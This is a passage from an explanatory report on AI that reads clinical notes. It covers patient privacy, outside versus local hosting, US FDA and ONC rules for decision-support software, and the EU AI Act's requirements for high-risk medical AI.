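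Notes also contain remarks that patients never expected many people to read, such as a suspicion of violence at home or a relative's psychiatric illness. A note-reading system can move such a remark from a ten-year-old letter to a summary that every clinician opens. It can also turn "drank heavily after the divorce" into a code for alcohol dependence, which clinicians in other departments then see. A hospital can limit these problems by restricting which notes the software reads and which facts it extracts.

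### Outside providers and local models

A hospital that uses a commercial model usually sends text to the computers of the company that provides it. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires the hospital to have a contract with any company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. Under a no-retention agreement, the company also promises to delete the text once the model has produced its output. PhysioNet, which gives researchers intensive care notes with the identifying details removed, told them in 2023 not to send the notes to ordinary online chatbots. It pointed them to cloud services where they could opt out of having the company's staff review the text.

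A hospital can rarely check that a provider has deleted all its records of what the model read and wrote. If the provider has deleted them, it can't help explain a wrong answer later, so the hospital has to keep its own copy.

The alternative is to run the model on the hospital's own computers, as Griot and colleagues did, so that the text never leaves the hospital's network. An employee could still ask the model about a neighbor, so the software needs to check who may open which record. Local hosting can also reduce accuracy. A hospital with limited computing power may have to use a smaller or compressed model, and some of these did much worse than others in tests by Eapen and colleagues and by Saukkoriipi and colleagues.

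Training a model on notes can leave passages in its parameters that a user may later extract. A model that only reads a note to answer a question doesn't store it there. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered names and contact details word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) had little success with simple attacks on an older kind of model trained on hospital notes, but warned that better attacks might work. A hospital that trains a model on its own notes should treat the model as confidential too.

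### When decision support is a medical device

In the United States, software that counts as a medical device is subject to oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which may include review before sale. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from the definition of a device. The exemption, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has four criteria, and the software must meet all of them:

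1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

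The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a January 6, 2026 revision replaced the 2022 version. The National Law Review pointed out that the revision still contained, perhaps by oversight, a statement that software for time-critical decisions fails the third criterion. The FDA deleted a reference to such decisions in a corrected version issued on January 29. Time pressure now matters mainly under the fourth criterion, because a clinician in a hurry can't review the basis of the advice.

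Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the corrected text, which lists discharge summaries among the medical information that exempt software may analyze, so reading notes does not by itself make software a device. In the FDA's examples, a sepsis alarm is a device whether or not it uses notes, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. COMPOSER-LLM's alerts fit that description. The FDA gives patient summaries as an example of output that meets the third criterion, so a tool like ChatEHR could be exempt if it also meets the other three.

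### A fixed rule and a model that has read 300 notes

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers disclose four kinds of information. The table shows how they apply to the statin reminder for the invented patient and to a model that suggests ezetimibe after reading 300 of her notes.

| Information to disclose | Statin rule | Model that has read 300 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | Simple to state, and a routine visit is not urgent | Simple for one task, difficult for a tool that answers any question |
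| Data the software uses | Age, diabetes code, statin orders | Which notes it read, and which it skipped or cut off |
| How developers built and tested it | The guideline behind the rule | The training data and results on similar notes |
| Facts about this patient, including gaps | "Diabetes on problem list; no statin order found" | The passages behind the advice, and any that contradict them |

The rule should easily qualify for the exemption. A doctor can check its three inputs in seconds, and the FDA's examples of exempt software include reminders for preventive care and lists of suitable cholesterol drugs. The FDA evidently doesn't expect every rule to search the notes, because several of its exempt examples use only diagnoses, test results and similar data. Someone could still argue that a rule that ignores the note about this patient's aching thighs fails the FDA's test that recommendations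 should come from inputs that "do not omit material information".

Whether a doctor can review the basis of the model's advice depends on what counts as the basis. If it is everything the model read, no doctor can review it during a visit, since 300 notes of 400 words each would take about eight hours to read. If it is the few passages that support the advice, a doctor can review them in a minute. The FDA seems open to the second interpretation, since it advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first, with further detail available.

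The short version has two weaknesses. A model's explanation of its answer is also generated text, and the passages it cites may not be the ones that determined the answer. The doctor also can't confirm that something is absent, such as a reaction to ezetimibe, from a few passages.

One of the FDA's examples is software similar to a note-reading model. It reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its use is not urgent. The FDA still classifies it as a device because the clinician can't see which information from the record it considers, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. A note-reading model that didn't disclose this information would presumably be a device too.

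Extraction makes the fourth criterion easier to meet, because the doctor has only the dated sentence behind one code to check.

The criterion concerns whether clinicians can review the advice, but in experiments with deliberately wrong advice, they often accepted errors they could have caught. The FDA discusses this automation bias mainly as a reason to regulate urgent or highly automated uses. Developers also initially decide for themselves whether their software is exempt, so a wrong decision may go unnoticed.

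### Certification rules for record systems

Decision support that the FDA does not regulate may still have to meet the federal certification rules for electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification program. The program is voluntary, but Mintz (2024) reports that more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

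The certification rules partly explain why conventional decision support uses coded data. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) describes a criterion that requires certified software to let hospitals activate rules that use problems, medications, allergies, demographics, laboratory results, vital signs, implanted devices and procedures. The list does not include notes. For predictive tools, however, the criterion covers any data in the federal standard data set, which includes several types of note.

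Since January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool has also had to show users 31 facts about it, often called a model card. These include who built and funded the tool, what data the developers trained it on, how well it performs and what its known risks are. ONC is abolishing this requirement. Its final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026. It removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises seven, including the one on decision support. According to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), developers will no longer have to show the model card, keep it up to date or apply ONC's risk management requirements to predictive tools. The main changes take effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

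According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside.

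The commenters have the better argument on this point, because evidence that clinicians ignored the cards doesn't show that purchasing committees did. But the loss may be smaller than it looks, because developers who want the FDA exemption still have a reason to disclose most of the same information. The FDA recommends describing the data and test results behind the advice. A model card also could never show a hospital how well a tool reads the notes of that hospital's clinicians. Hospitals that want the 31 facts can require them in their contracts, though large hospital systems are better placed to do this than small clinics.

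### The European Union

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a clinician can review. In 2017 its Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. Even a simple rule-based alert can therefore fall under medical device law.

The EU's AI Act (2024) adds requirements for AI but does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs one. A language model that writes advice from notes would usually be subject to both the AI Act and device law, while the statin rule would be subject only to device law.

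Providers of high-risk AI must manage its risks, control the quality of their data, document how the system works, make it keep logs automatically, and give users clear instructions. They must also design it so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of automation bias. The system must be robust and secure against attempts to manipulate it, which would include instructions hidden in a patient record. A hospital that uses the system must assign trained people to supervise it, keep the logs for at least six months, and inform the provider of serious incidents. These duties would produce much of the record that is now missing.

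The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists individually, including the triage of emergency patients. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, so it will apply to most decision support that reads clinical notes. In the meantime, these systems must still meet the medical device rules, which also require manufacturers to report serious incidents.
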